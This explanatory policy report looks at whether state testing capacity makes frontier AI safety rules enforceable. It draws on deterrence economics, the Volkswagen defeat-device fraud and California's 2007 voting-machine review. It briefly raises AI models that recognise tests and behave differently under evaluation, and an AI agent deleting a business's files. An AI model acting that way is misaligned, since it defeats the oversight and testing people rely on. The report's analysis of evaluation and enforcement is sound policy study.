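# Whether government capacity to test AI systems independently makes safety rules enforceable

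## What it takes to enforce a safety rule, and who can do the testing

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When a rule requires a new model to be safe and the company says it is safe to release, an official has to decide whether that is true. The company usually holds most of the detailed evidence. A government that runs its own tests gains a second source of evidence, but whether the rule is enforced also depends on how it defines a breach, whether testers can get access to the model, and whether officials will act on a bad result.

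In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York launched a state programme to test AI models because she thought the stakes were too high to take the companies "at their word". It is the first such programme in the United States, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. More than 80 scientists will contribute to the work of a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. However, the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly and has no right to see unreleased models.

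A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves under stated conditions. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harmful things or helping others do them. A model with a dangerous ability can therefore still be fit for release if its safeguards work. Independent testing here means testing by a body that the tested company does not choose, pay or control, which is stricter than the everyday meaning.

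### From a rule to a sanction

A safety rule constrains a company that would rather ignore it only if five steps hold:

1. The rule defines a breach in terms that a test can show.
2. The testers have access to the product, in the version that people actually use.
3. The test is valid, meaning that it measures the product's real behaviour.
4. The finding survives challenge by the company, if necessary in court.
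5. Some authority has the legal power to act on the finding, and the will to use it.

These steps are the yardstick for every case below, from diesel engines to AI models.

The wording of a rule can make it impossible to enforce. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). No laboratory can test for that directly, but it can check something narrower, such as whether a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, from a list the company has never seen. SB 53 leaves the choice of such thresholds largely to the companies. A large developer must publish its own safety framework and, as the law firm Morrison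 Foerster explains, faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with that framework. A developer can therefore make its framework harder to violate by writing it vaguely.

Current testing is weak on both access and validity. In a survey of the field at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Companies also updated their systems frequently without letting testers re-examine them, so a sound finding about one version might not apply to the next. Validity is uncertain because the test questions may have been in the model's training data, and because the result of an adversarial test depends heavily on the tester's skill. A tester who fails to extract a dangerous answer may simply be bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability.

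Legislators can give a regulator the power to act, but that doesn't guarantee the regulator will use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats serious incidents differently depending on the system involved. If the incident involves a high-risk AI system, the Act expressly tasks the competent authority with responding, for example with a recall. If it involves a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, the European Commission has discretion over whether to intervene in a comparable way.

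### Who does the testing

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, sorts assessors into first parties (the supplier), second parties (the buyer), third parties with no interest in the transaction, and government. The "third party" category is too broad for this report. An assessor with no stake in the sale still has a financial interest in the assessment, as a set of NIST slides points out. For enforcement, what matters is who selects the tester and who pays for the test. These two factors distinguish five arrangements, listed here from least to most independent.

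The company can test its own model, with the deepest access and staff who know the system. But it is also racing to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

A company may instead pick and pay an outside assessor. The assessor brings an outside perspective but wants to be hired again. Even unpaid evaluators of frontier models depend on the company's goodwill when they need non-public information. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments.

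Under a stricter arrangement, someone other than the company chooses the assessor from a list of licensed firms, and ideally a common fund pays for the work. The company then can't shop for a lenient assessor. Licensing requires a public body that can withdraw an assessor's licence for poor work.

A regulator can also run confirmatory tests, which repeat tests whose results the company has already reported. It needs to repeat only some of them, because a company that does not know which results the regulator will check has reason to be careful with all of them. Car-emissions regulators do this, and did so when Volkswagen sold its diesel cars. But if a test is flawed, repeating it faithfully will produce the same misleading result.

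A full government laboratory designs its own tests and decides what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to this for frontier models, though it has no regulatory powers. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Testers need access as well as independence from the company, and more independent testers tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues accept that public agencies do valuable evaluations but oppose relying on them for most audits. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that it is unwise to concentrate power over AI oversight in one institution. They propose private auditors under public supervision. A well-funded public laboratory could in principle disprove the staffing argument, but the argument about concentrated power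 would stand however good the laboratory was. Private auditors would still need a supervisor able to tell a good audit from a bad one, and it is hard to see how a public body with no testing skill of its own could do that.

### What deters a company

The economics of enforcement gives a simple way to see how the steps combine. In Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the starting point of the modern literature, a person breaks a rule if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. For a company that is indifferent to risk, this means that a rule deters a breach when

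*probability of sanction × penalty > gain from the breach.*

If the rule is testable, the first step holds and four remain. Each has some chance of success, given that the step before it has succeeded, and the probability of sanction is the product of those four chances.

The figures in this example are invented. Testers have a 90% chance of getting adequate access, their test has a 60% chance of detecting the breach, the finding has an 80% chance of surviving challenge, and an authority then has a 10% chance of acting. Multiplied together, these give a 4.3% chance that the breach is penalised. If the breach is worth $100 million to the company, only a penalty above about $2.3 billion will deter it. Better testing and an authority more likely to act change the result as follows.

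| Chance of detection | Chance of action | Probability of sanction | Penalty needed to deter a $100m breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.3% | $2.3bn |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.5% | $1.5bn |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 21.6% | $463m |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 32.4% | $309m |

Raising the probability of detection from 0.6 to 0.9 is a large technical improvement, but it adds only about 2 percentage points to the probability of sanction when the authority rarely acts, compared with about 11 when it acts half the time. Testing capacity and legal power multiply each other, so neither deters violations if the other is zero.

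Better detection cuts the required penalty by a third in both settings, but its effect differs once the law caps the penalty. With a cap of $400 million (again invented), better detection raises the expected penalty from $17 million to $26 million if action is unlikely, and the company still gains by breaking the rule. If action is as likely as not, the expected penalty rises from $86 million to $130 million, and the company no longer gains.

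Becker shows that with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to detect rarely and fine enormously, because detection is expensive and fines are nearly free. This is an objection to spending public money on laboratories at all, but in practice fines are limited because companies have finite assets and legislatures set ceilings. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million, and the final figure is $1 million per violation. An earlier and stricter bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, had tied penalties to the cost of computing, at up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On the invented probabilities above, a $1 million penalty amounts to an expected cost of about $43,000. Even certain punishment would deter only breaches worth less than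 $1 million each, unless violations multiply or the bad publicity costs more than the fine.

Wrongly clearing guilty companies and wrongly punishing innocent ones also weaken deterrence. In the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) write *p* for the probability of detection, ε<sub>A</sub> for the chance that a guilty party escapes and ε<sub>C</sub> for the chance that an innocent one is punished. With a fine *f*, a company then profits from a breach when its gain exceeds *p*(1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>)*f*. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a company that may be punished anyway gains less by complying. In the example, a survival rate of 0.8 corresponds to an ε<sub>A</sub> of 0.2. If compliant companies came under the same scrutiny and wrongly lost one case in ten, the penalty needed would rise from $2.3 billion to about $2.6 billion.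 A crude test that fails safe models therefore weakens enforcement as well as harming the companies.

The model is a simplification. The chances probably depend on one another, since a clear and well-documented finding may push a reluctant authority to act. Testing also has value apart from sanctions. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI found problems that the developers then fixed.

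### Enforcement without a state laboratory

Many lawmakers have chosen to rely on disclosure instead. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that companies also may not stop covered employees from revealing dangers or violations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to stay sensible and that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Disclosure also produces evidence that can support better rules later. Many breaches of such a law can be proved without testing an AI system. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish a framework, and an employee with the internal record of an unreported incident has evidence that few outside testers could get.

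Liability also has strengths. Polinsky and Shavell observe that victims who know who injured them have both the information and the motive to sue, which may be why accident law is mostly private. Courts can also measure past harm more easily than regulators can estimate future harm. This is a serious argument for AI liability, because estimates of the expected harm from AI vary enormously.

The same analysis shows the limits of private suits. When victims cannot tell who caused the harm, society may need public investigation, as with many environmental and safety violations. A business whose AI agent deletes its files knows whom to sue, but a hospital hit by malicious software may never learn which model, if any, helped to write it. A very large harm may also exceed everything the company owns. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of a chemical tank, the authorities can penalise substandard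 storage, or wait and penalise a spill. The penalty for substandard storage can be lower for the same deterrent effect, which matters when the owner's assets are limited, but somebody has to inspect the tank, just as somebody has to test an AI model before release.

Disclosure and whistleblowing depend on what people inside the company already know. If the company's evaluations were too weak to find a dangerous ability, its staff have nothing to reveal. Its published assurance may be false but still lawful, since the committee's analysis also records an exemption for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Outsiders have little information either. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that in the EU, where public information about models is limited, supervision and enforcement fall almost entirely on public authorities. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not treat disclosure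 as sufficient. The "verify" half of their formula has government bodies check the companies' claims, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while the federal approach remains largely voluntary, as Tam reports in *United States* (2026).

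## The Volkswagen diesel cars: one fraud, two regulators

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cut pollution during laboratory tests and let it rise on the road. Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, but no American regulator heard of it until August 2015. Volkswagen sold far more cars with such software in Europe. A public laboratory there had published measurements showing high on-road diesel emissions by 2011, three years before an American university reported on Volkswagen's cars, but American regulators forced the company to confess. Comparing the United States with Europe helps separate the contribution of testing from that of the law.

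### How the cars passed

The dispute was about nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that help form ozone and damage health. To sell a new car in the United States, a maker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to sell it in California it also needs approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen accepted as true a detailed account of how it obtained both. The maker itself runs a published federal test for each model year and each group of similar vehicles, and sends EPA the results. During the test, the car stays in place with its wheels turning on rollers, called a dynamometer, while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust.

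The application must also list and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as temperature or speed and changes how the emission controls work. If such a device weakens the controls in normal driving, EPA treats it as a defeat device and refuses the certificate, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. American law therefore required the maker to disclose how the car would behave outside the roller test, as well as limiting its emissions during the test.

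In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not build a diesel that met the stricter American limits and still attracted enough buyers. Instead, they wrote software that recognised the test's published driving schedule. The car ran in a mode that met the limit during a test, but otherwise used one that sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Audi, a subsidiary, developed the larger 3.0-litre engines, which clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Its software injected less of the solution in ordinary driving, so the car could have a smaller tank for it, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

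When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check of the steering wheel's angle, because the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the revised software in customers' cars through an update that it presented to regulators as an improvement.

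Regulators use a fixed, published test so that two laboratories get the same number from the same car and makers know in advance what they must achieve. But software can easily recognise such a test, so a confirmatory test cannot catch a car programmed to cheat. EPA had known of this danger since at least 1998, when it settled with seven makers of heavy diesel engines over software that let NOx emissions rise on the highway. The agencies' routine checks still missed Volkswagen's software for years. Evaluations of AI models could fail in the same way if the models can recognise tests.

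### Three cars on the road

The American investigation began with European research. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded European NOx limits by an average factor of 4 to 7. Their results prompted the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, to commission road tests from West Virginia University. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, who adds that serendipity played a major role.

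In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels, with portable instruments that analyse the exhaust as the car moves. They drove five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, covering motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The two Volkswagens also went through the official test cycle on rollers at CARB's laboratory in El Monte. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

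| Car | NOx control | On the road | On CARB's rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | No roller test |

The team tried to rule out ordinary explanations. They began the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones, so the conditions favoured the cars. They scanned all three cars for faults and found none. They also checked their portable equipment against CARB's laboratory instruments.

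However, the results did not prove cheating, and in May 2014 a reader could reasonably have blamed a technical fault. Over nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged about six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit when cruising steadily on flat roads. The Jetta emitted more while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, and Thompson and colleagues suspected that this stopped the NOx trap from emptying. They also warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about a whole class of vehicle.

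A state laboratory contributed even at this stage. The road tests alone would have shown only that two cars had high emissions. CARB's laboratory tests showed that the same cars could run clean, which raised the question of what was turning down their emissions controls on the road.

### Sixteen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014, before its final report. According to the US Department of Justice, supervisors decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April a task force presented the possible financial consequences, including the fines per vehicle, to one of those supervisors. CARB, working with EPA, asked the company increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. On October 1, 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap between road and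 laboratory emissions.

In December 2014 Volkswagen began a voluntary recall of roughly 500,000 cars to install new software that it said would solve the problem. According to its compliance letter of September 18, 2015, CARB began confirmatory tests in May 2015 on a 2012 car with the recall software. The car now failed the NOx limit on some official test cycles. Its emissions on the road had fallen but were still far higher than they should have been.

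CARB's engineers then devised their own test, running one phase of the official driving cycle repeatedly on the rollers. NOx emissions rose as the test went on. Traffic, hills and driving style could not explain the increase, because the car was in a laboratory and its speeds came from the official cycle. CARB gave Volkswagen the results in July.

According to EPA's notice of violation, the formal accusation that followed, none of the technical causes Volkswagen had suggested could explain CARB's measurements. The agencies had made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and Volkswagen could not sell the cars without approval.

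Two Volkswagen employees met a CARB official on August 5 and did not reveal the software. On August 18 supervisors approved a script for the next meeting that continued to hide it. The next day an employee disobeyed the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted to the defeat device on September 3. Volkswagen disclosed that all three generations of the 2.0-litre engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification testing, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

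EPA issued its notice on September 18, and California sent its letter the same day (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The case then covered nearly half a million cars (Yacobucci 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

The regulators' tests ruled out the innocent explanations one by one, while the withheld approvals made delay expensive for the company. But the tests did not find the software, and regulators learned of it only when an employee departed from what the company had planned to say.

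### The engines that CARB approved on trust

For the larger 3.0-litre engines, CARB used the same legal power without testing. In January 2015 it told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with this engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the smaller engine's problem. Audi employees gave that assurance in a presentation on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that the assurance was false.

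Both regulators expanded their testing after Volkswagen confessed in September. On September 25, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*), and CARB told carmakers that it would use enhanced procedures for diesels. In a letter of November 2, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had run a new screening test, in addition to the official cycles, on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. The tests had produced evidence of defeat devices, and CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* lists six models from three of the group's brands. EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day, alleging emissions of up to nine times the standard, according to the Congressional Research Service.

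Volkswagen at first publicly denied the charge. Within three weeks, Audi had admitted to EPA that the engines contained three undisclosed control devices and conceded that one met the legal definition of a defeat device. CARB reported that the companies also told regulators the issue extended to every 3.0-litre diesel from the 2009 to 2016 model years. The comparison with March is imperfect, because by November Volkswagen had already confessed to one fraud and its denials carried less weight. But in March the regulators had the power to refuse approval and gave up that power in return for a false assurance.

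### What it cost Volkswagen

In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* divides that sum into a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Volkswagen had already agreed to settlements of up to $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre cars. Together these come to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. Much of the money was for owners and for projects to reduce pollution. The company also had to test its cars with the kind of portable instruments that had revealed the fraud.

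The criminal fine could have been much larger. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, prosecutors calculated a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. They took about 20% off the bottom figure because Volkswagen had cooperated, then subtracted $11 billion for its payments to consumers and an environmental trust.

The Volkswagen case suggests a weakness in Becker's argument for combining rare detection with enormous fines. When engineers explained the defeat device to a supervisor in November 2006, he decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. Penalties on this scale evidently do little to deter managers who expect the fraud to stay hidden, or who will have moved on by the time it is discovered.

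Testing was still needed after the settlements to judge the repairs. CARB rejected a Volkswagen recall plan for 2.0-litre cars in January 2016, according to its *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. EPA and CARB approved a remedy for the newest 2.0-litre cars a year later, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*.

### Europe had the measurements first

European Regulation 715/2007 also banned defeat devices, with an engine-protection exception similar to the American one, but the approval system was different. Under European type approval, a maker needs the consent of only one national authority to sell a model throughout the EU. A "technical service", a testing firm designated by the authority and paid by the maker, runs or supervises the tests. Makers could choose both the authority and the firm, so strict authorities and firms risked losing makers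 to more lenient ones.

European authorities also had less information. Until 2016, carmakers did not have to give them a full account of the strategies a car's software used to adjust its emission controls, so an official who wanted to know about one would have had to ask. In the United States, an application that left out such a strategy was a false statement to the government.

The Joint Research Centre's findings led the Commission to set up a working group to design a road test for future cars, but they did not affect enforcement. ICCT (2014) later analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. The data on European vehicles came from third parties, all but one of which belonged to the working group. So the people drafting the new test held evidence that the old one was failing. They treated it as a reason to improve the test and did not investigate whether cars already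 on sale were breaking the existing law.

This was partly excusable. Exceeding the limit on the road was not in itself illegal, since the limit applied to the laboratory cycle, and high emissions across many makes suggested a weakness in the test rather than one company's fraud. But the American regulators' road measurements did not prove a breach either, until the regulators made the company explain them.

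In 2017, a European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded that the Commission and national governments had known for years about the gap between laboratory and road emissions, largely through the Joint Research Centre. It also found that no authority had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. The committee held that the Commission had no specific duty to search for them itself, but should have made sure that member states enforced the ban. It also blamed governments for delaying the road test.

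Europe's penalties came later and were lighter. In 2018 prosecutors in the German city of Braunschweig imposed €1 billion on Volkswagen over 10.7 million cars worldwide, which is less than €100 per car. Only €5 million of that was a fine, the maximum German law allowed, and the rest confiscated the company's gains. The American total includes compensation to owners, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but compensation alone does not explain the gap.

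EU legislators responded with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities must now check at least one car on the market for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The Commission can test vehicles at its own expense, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Joint Research Centre, which in 2011 could only publish its findings, now carries out tests for the Commission, which can penalise makers. New models have also had to pass a road test since 2017.

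### Laboratories or law

A university team found the discrepancy for less than the price of a few of the cars it tested. EPA and CARB had laboratories throughout, yet certified the cars year after year, so American government laboratories alone can't be credited with the outcome. The division of credit in Thiruvengadam's slides seems fair: the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and CARB "carried the torch".

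The university did not have the resources to continue the investigation. Its project covered three cars and ended with a report. When Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, somebody had to obtain a recalled car, repeat the measurements, design a new test and check the company's explanations one at a time. CARB could do this for over a year, and it used the findings directly in a decision that it had the authority to make. A regulator without a laboratory could perhaps have hired the university for the same work, provided the testers answered to the regulator and could run a different test whenever the company changed its explanation.

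Legal powers were just as necessary as testing. A carmaker selling in the United States could not apply to another agency in place of EPA, and it needed a new certificate every year, so regulators could put pressure on the company before they had proved anything. EPA could also order a recall, and refusing would have been a separate violation, as EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains. The Joint Research Centre had good measurements but no such powers, and nothing happened to the makers. CARB did not test Audi's engines in March 2015, and the cars went on sale despite its powers.

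American officials could refuse approval with little political risk, because diesels were a small part of the American car market and Volkswagen was a foreign company. In Europe, about half of new cars were diesels, and several governments had large carmakers to protect. The case therefore can't show how much of the result came from American officials' powers and how much from their willingness to use them.

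In January 2017 EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing undisclosed emissions software in about 104,000 Jeep and Ram diesels. The agency attributed the discovery to a screening programme it had begun after Volkswagen's confession, in which its own engineers tested cars beyond the published cycle. Fiat Chrysler had factories and a large workforce in the United States, and much more political weight there than Volkswagen, but the agency still acted against it. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022.

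## California's 2007 review of certified voting machines

In 2007 the California Secretary of State, the elected official who approves the state's voting machines, had no laboratory comparable to the ones EPA and CARB had before Volkswagen began to cheat. Debra Bowen, who took office that January, brought in university computer scientists to attack three voting systems the state had already certified. Two weeks after they finished, she withdrew approval from all three and restored it with strict conditions.

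Of the older cases, this one is the most similar to testing an AI model. The product was complex software, and its makers kept the code confidential. It had already passed an official check, but nobody had established how it would behave when skilled people tried to misuse it.

### What the vendors' laboratories checked

California counties used two main kinds of machine. A direct recording electronic (DRE) machine, usually with a touch screen, stores votes in its memory. An optical scanner counts paper ballots that voters have marked, so officials can check the scanner's count by hand. Private laboratories, known as Independent Testing Authorities, tested both kinds against federal standards. The manufacturer (or vendor) chose the laboratory and paid for the testing.

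Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), whose team attacked voting machines for California and Ohio to test their security, write that these companies mostly tested general functionality, usability and accessibility, and did no substantial security testing. A machine could count every ballot correctly in the laboratory and still be easy for an intruder to alter.

California counties could not buy or use a voting system without the Secretary of State's approval, and the state's specifications had to make systems "safe from fraud or manipulation" (*2007 California Elections Code Article 1. Procedures For Approval Of Voting Systems*, Justia, 2007). But the statute let the Secretary employ at most three expert technicians to help examine a system, at the applicant's expense, and three people had little chance of finding the weak points in a large body of unfamiliar code.

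Outsiders could not easily review certified voting systems themselves. Bishop and Wagner (2007) recall in *Risks of E-voting* that vendors often answered requests for independent reviews by saying the code was confidential.

### Seven weeks with the source code

Bowen published draft criteria for a "top-to-bottom review" on March 22, 2007. Four days later she sent a demand to Election Systems & Software (ES&S), one of the four main vendors. Within 30 days, the company had to supply a working system and its source code and pay the reasonable costs of reviewing the code. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus Precinct Ballot*, an order from January 2008, sets out the legal basis for the demand. Bowen relied on a statutory duty to review voting systems periodically and on conditions the state had attached to its approval of the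 ES&S system in April 2006. The state had therefore secured its right to demand access before Bowen took office and before anyone had planned this review.

The California Secretary of State's office announced an agreement with the University of California in May. The office described the project as the first of its kind in the nation, according to Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review*. The California Secretary of State (2007) wanted both specialists in voting technology and security experts who might never have studied a voting machine, so that some reviewers would see the systems fresh. The reviewers came from well beyond California, including from the University of Pennsylvania and Cleveland State University. Blaze, in *California voting systems code review now released*, counts 42 researchers, including himself.

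Computer scientists Matt Bishop of UC Davis and David Wagner of UC Berkeley led the work. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes how they divided the work, and the California Secretary of State lists each group's tasks.

| Review | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Wagner | Read the earlier laboratory and state test reports, and the instructions for running an election with the system |
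| Source code | Wagner | Look for weaknesses in the program itself, with six or seven people per system |
| Attack ("red team") | Bishop | Try to compromise a working system |
| Accessibility | Bishop | Check whether voters with disabilities or other language needs could use the machines |

The review ran from May 31 to July 20. Eight certified systems were subject to review, but the researchers examined only three, one each from Diebold Election Systems, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia Voting Systems. Vendors held back four because they did not intend any county to use them after 2007, and ES&S delivered the eighth too late.

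Bishop considered the lack of time the study's major problem, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*. A short review can miss weaknesses, so the study's list of flaws is best read as a minimum.

### What the reviewers found

The red teams showed that they could compromise the security of all three systems, and the source code reviewers explained why. According to the executive summaries reproduced in *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007), Diebold's technical controls were too weak to guarantee a trustworthy election, and serious design flaws had led directly to weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Many possible attacks on Hart's system would be extremely hard to detect and correct. Sherr, Stegers, Yee and their colleagues (2007) found significant weaknesses throughout the Sequoia system.

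The attacks and the code reviews support each other. A successful attack proves that a weakness can be exploited, but the weakness may be an isolated mistake that the vendor can fix in a week. The code reviews traced the weaknesses to the design, which a vendor cannot change quickly.

The accessibility review found that none of the three systems met the federal accessibility standards that the law required, according to The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*. The old laboratories did not usually test security, but they did test accessibility. They may have used an older standard. If they did not, their vendor-paid checks had failed even in an area they covered.

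### Was the test realistic?

Vendors and county officials objected that the researchers had worked under conditions no real attacker would have. The researchers had the source code and did not have to get past the seals, locked storage, poll workers and audits that protect machines during an election.

The second half of this is correct, and the reviewers had already said so. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the teams were to make no assumptions about protective measures that vendors, the state or counties might have adopted. Its conclusion that all three systems could be compromised applies "under these conditions".

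Blaze replied that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' built-in security did not work properly, which anyone could now see from the code reviews. He added that such machines would probably be very hard to protect reliably in real elections.

The attack tests showed that a capable person who reached the machines could compromise them. The tests did not measure how likely such a person was to reach them, and they are not evidence that anyone had ever altered a California election, so they support a narrower claim than some headlines suggested. A county that stored its machines carefully and checked its results by hand could fairly say that the red teams had not tested its elections.

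But the objection makes security depend on the procedures instead of the machine, so someone has to show that the procedures work. California's 58 counties did not all follow the same routine. Some people, including election staff and the vendor's technicians, are also allowed inside the locked room. When other testers examined the ES&S system later that year, they found that its tamper-evident seals could fail to reveal tampering. They examined only one system, and not in a polling place, but their finding is direct evidence against a procedure that vendors and counties relied on.

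The complaint about source code is weaker. Having the code saves an attacker time, but the reviewers had only seven weeks, while attackers could study the machines for the years that counties use them. A vendor that depends on secrecy also has to assume that no employee or contractor will ever leak the code. Blaze's claim about operational conditions also goes beyond what the attack tests showed. It was a reasonable expert judgement based on reading the code, but the review did not run mock elections to check it. AI developers can make the same complaint when evaluators test a model with its safeguards switched off. That kind of test, too, shows what the model can do but not what an ordinary user could get from it.

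### From findings to orders

Bowen acted under section 19222 of the state's Elections Code, which required the Secretary of State to review voting systems periodically to determine whether they were "defective, obsolete, or otherwise unacceptable", and allowed her to withdraw approval if they were. She did not have to prove that anyone had tampered with a vote or that a vendor had lied. Because "unacceptable" was such a broad standard, the dispute about realism mattered much less in law than in public debate.

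The section also barred a withdrawal from affecting any election less than six months away. The next statewide election was the presidential primary of February 5, 2008. Bowen announced her decisions late on Friday, August 3, the last working day before the six-month deadline.

The deadline hurried the review and also shortened the time to respond to it. Bowen held a public hearing on July 30 and accepted written comments until August 1. Rubin reported that the source code reports were online on August 2. The public could therefore comment on the attack results, but probably without seeing the source code analysis that answered the main criticism of them.

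Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* describes the orders. Bowen withdrew approval from every reviewed system and immediately granted it again with conditions, partly so that a single document would hold all the rules for each system. The consequences differed by machine:

- Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia DRE machines only for early voting and, on election day, one per polling place for voters with disabilities. Officials had to count by hand every ballot cast on them.
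- Hart's DRE machines stayed in general use, with tighter security and more auditing after the election.
- Optical scanners from all three vendors also stayed in use on those terms.

Counties across the state also had to reinstall the software on all components, close unneeded ports, and strengthen the security of their servers. Bowen banned all modem and wireless connections, added rules on seals and on recording who had custody of a machine, and required officials to count more ballots by hand in close races.

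Most of these conditions are procedures. Bowen had accepted that procedures matter, and she made compulsory what vendors had only pointed to. The hand counts also reduce the need to trust the software, since they can reveal a wrong total whatever caused it. She said her decisions favoured transparency and auditability, which explains her preference for scanners over DRE machines. The published findings do not by themselves explain why Hart fared better than its two competitors, because the reports on all three were severe. Bowen still had to use political and practical judgement to turn the test results into an order.

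Few people were fully satisfied. *Calif. tightens voting machine standards* (Lawrence, 2007) reported that Hart defended its equipment but promised to comply. Alan Dechert of the Open Voting Consortium complained in the Los Angeles Times that Bowen had not demanded changes to hardware or software. Most of the disabled voters and advocates at the hearing had warned against a return to paper.

County registrars predicted chaos at the primary. According to a report carried by Yahoo! News, 21 counties had to restrict their touch-screen machines and about 5 million voters would move to paper. The 5 million figure looks high, because Bowen said two-thirds to three-quarters of the 8.9 million people who voted in November 2006 had already used paper, which leaves at most about 3 million who had not. The 5 million may be registered voters rather than people who turned out.

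### The vendor that came late

ES&S cooperated too late for its InkaVote Plus system to be tested in the review. Only Los Angeles County used the system, which helped it meet the federal requirement for disabled access. After the March 26 demand, Bowen set a new deadline of May 11 and pressed the company twice more in June. ES&S agreed to take part on June 25 and delivered the last items the next day.

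On August 3 Bowen withdrew approval of the company's system without any test results. She did so because the company had made the system "unacceptable" under section 19222 by preventing the review, and because it had broken the access conditions of its 2006 approval. Companies have a reason to delay tests when a regulator must prove a defect before acting, but Bowen could remove this system from the market because of the delay itself.

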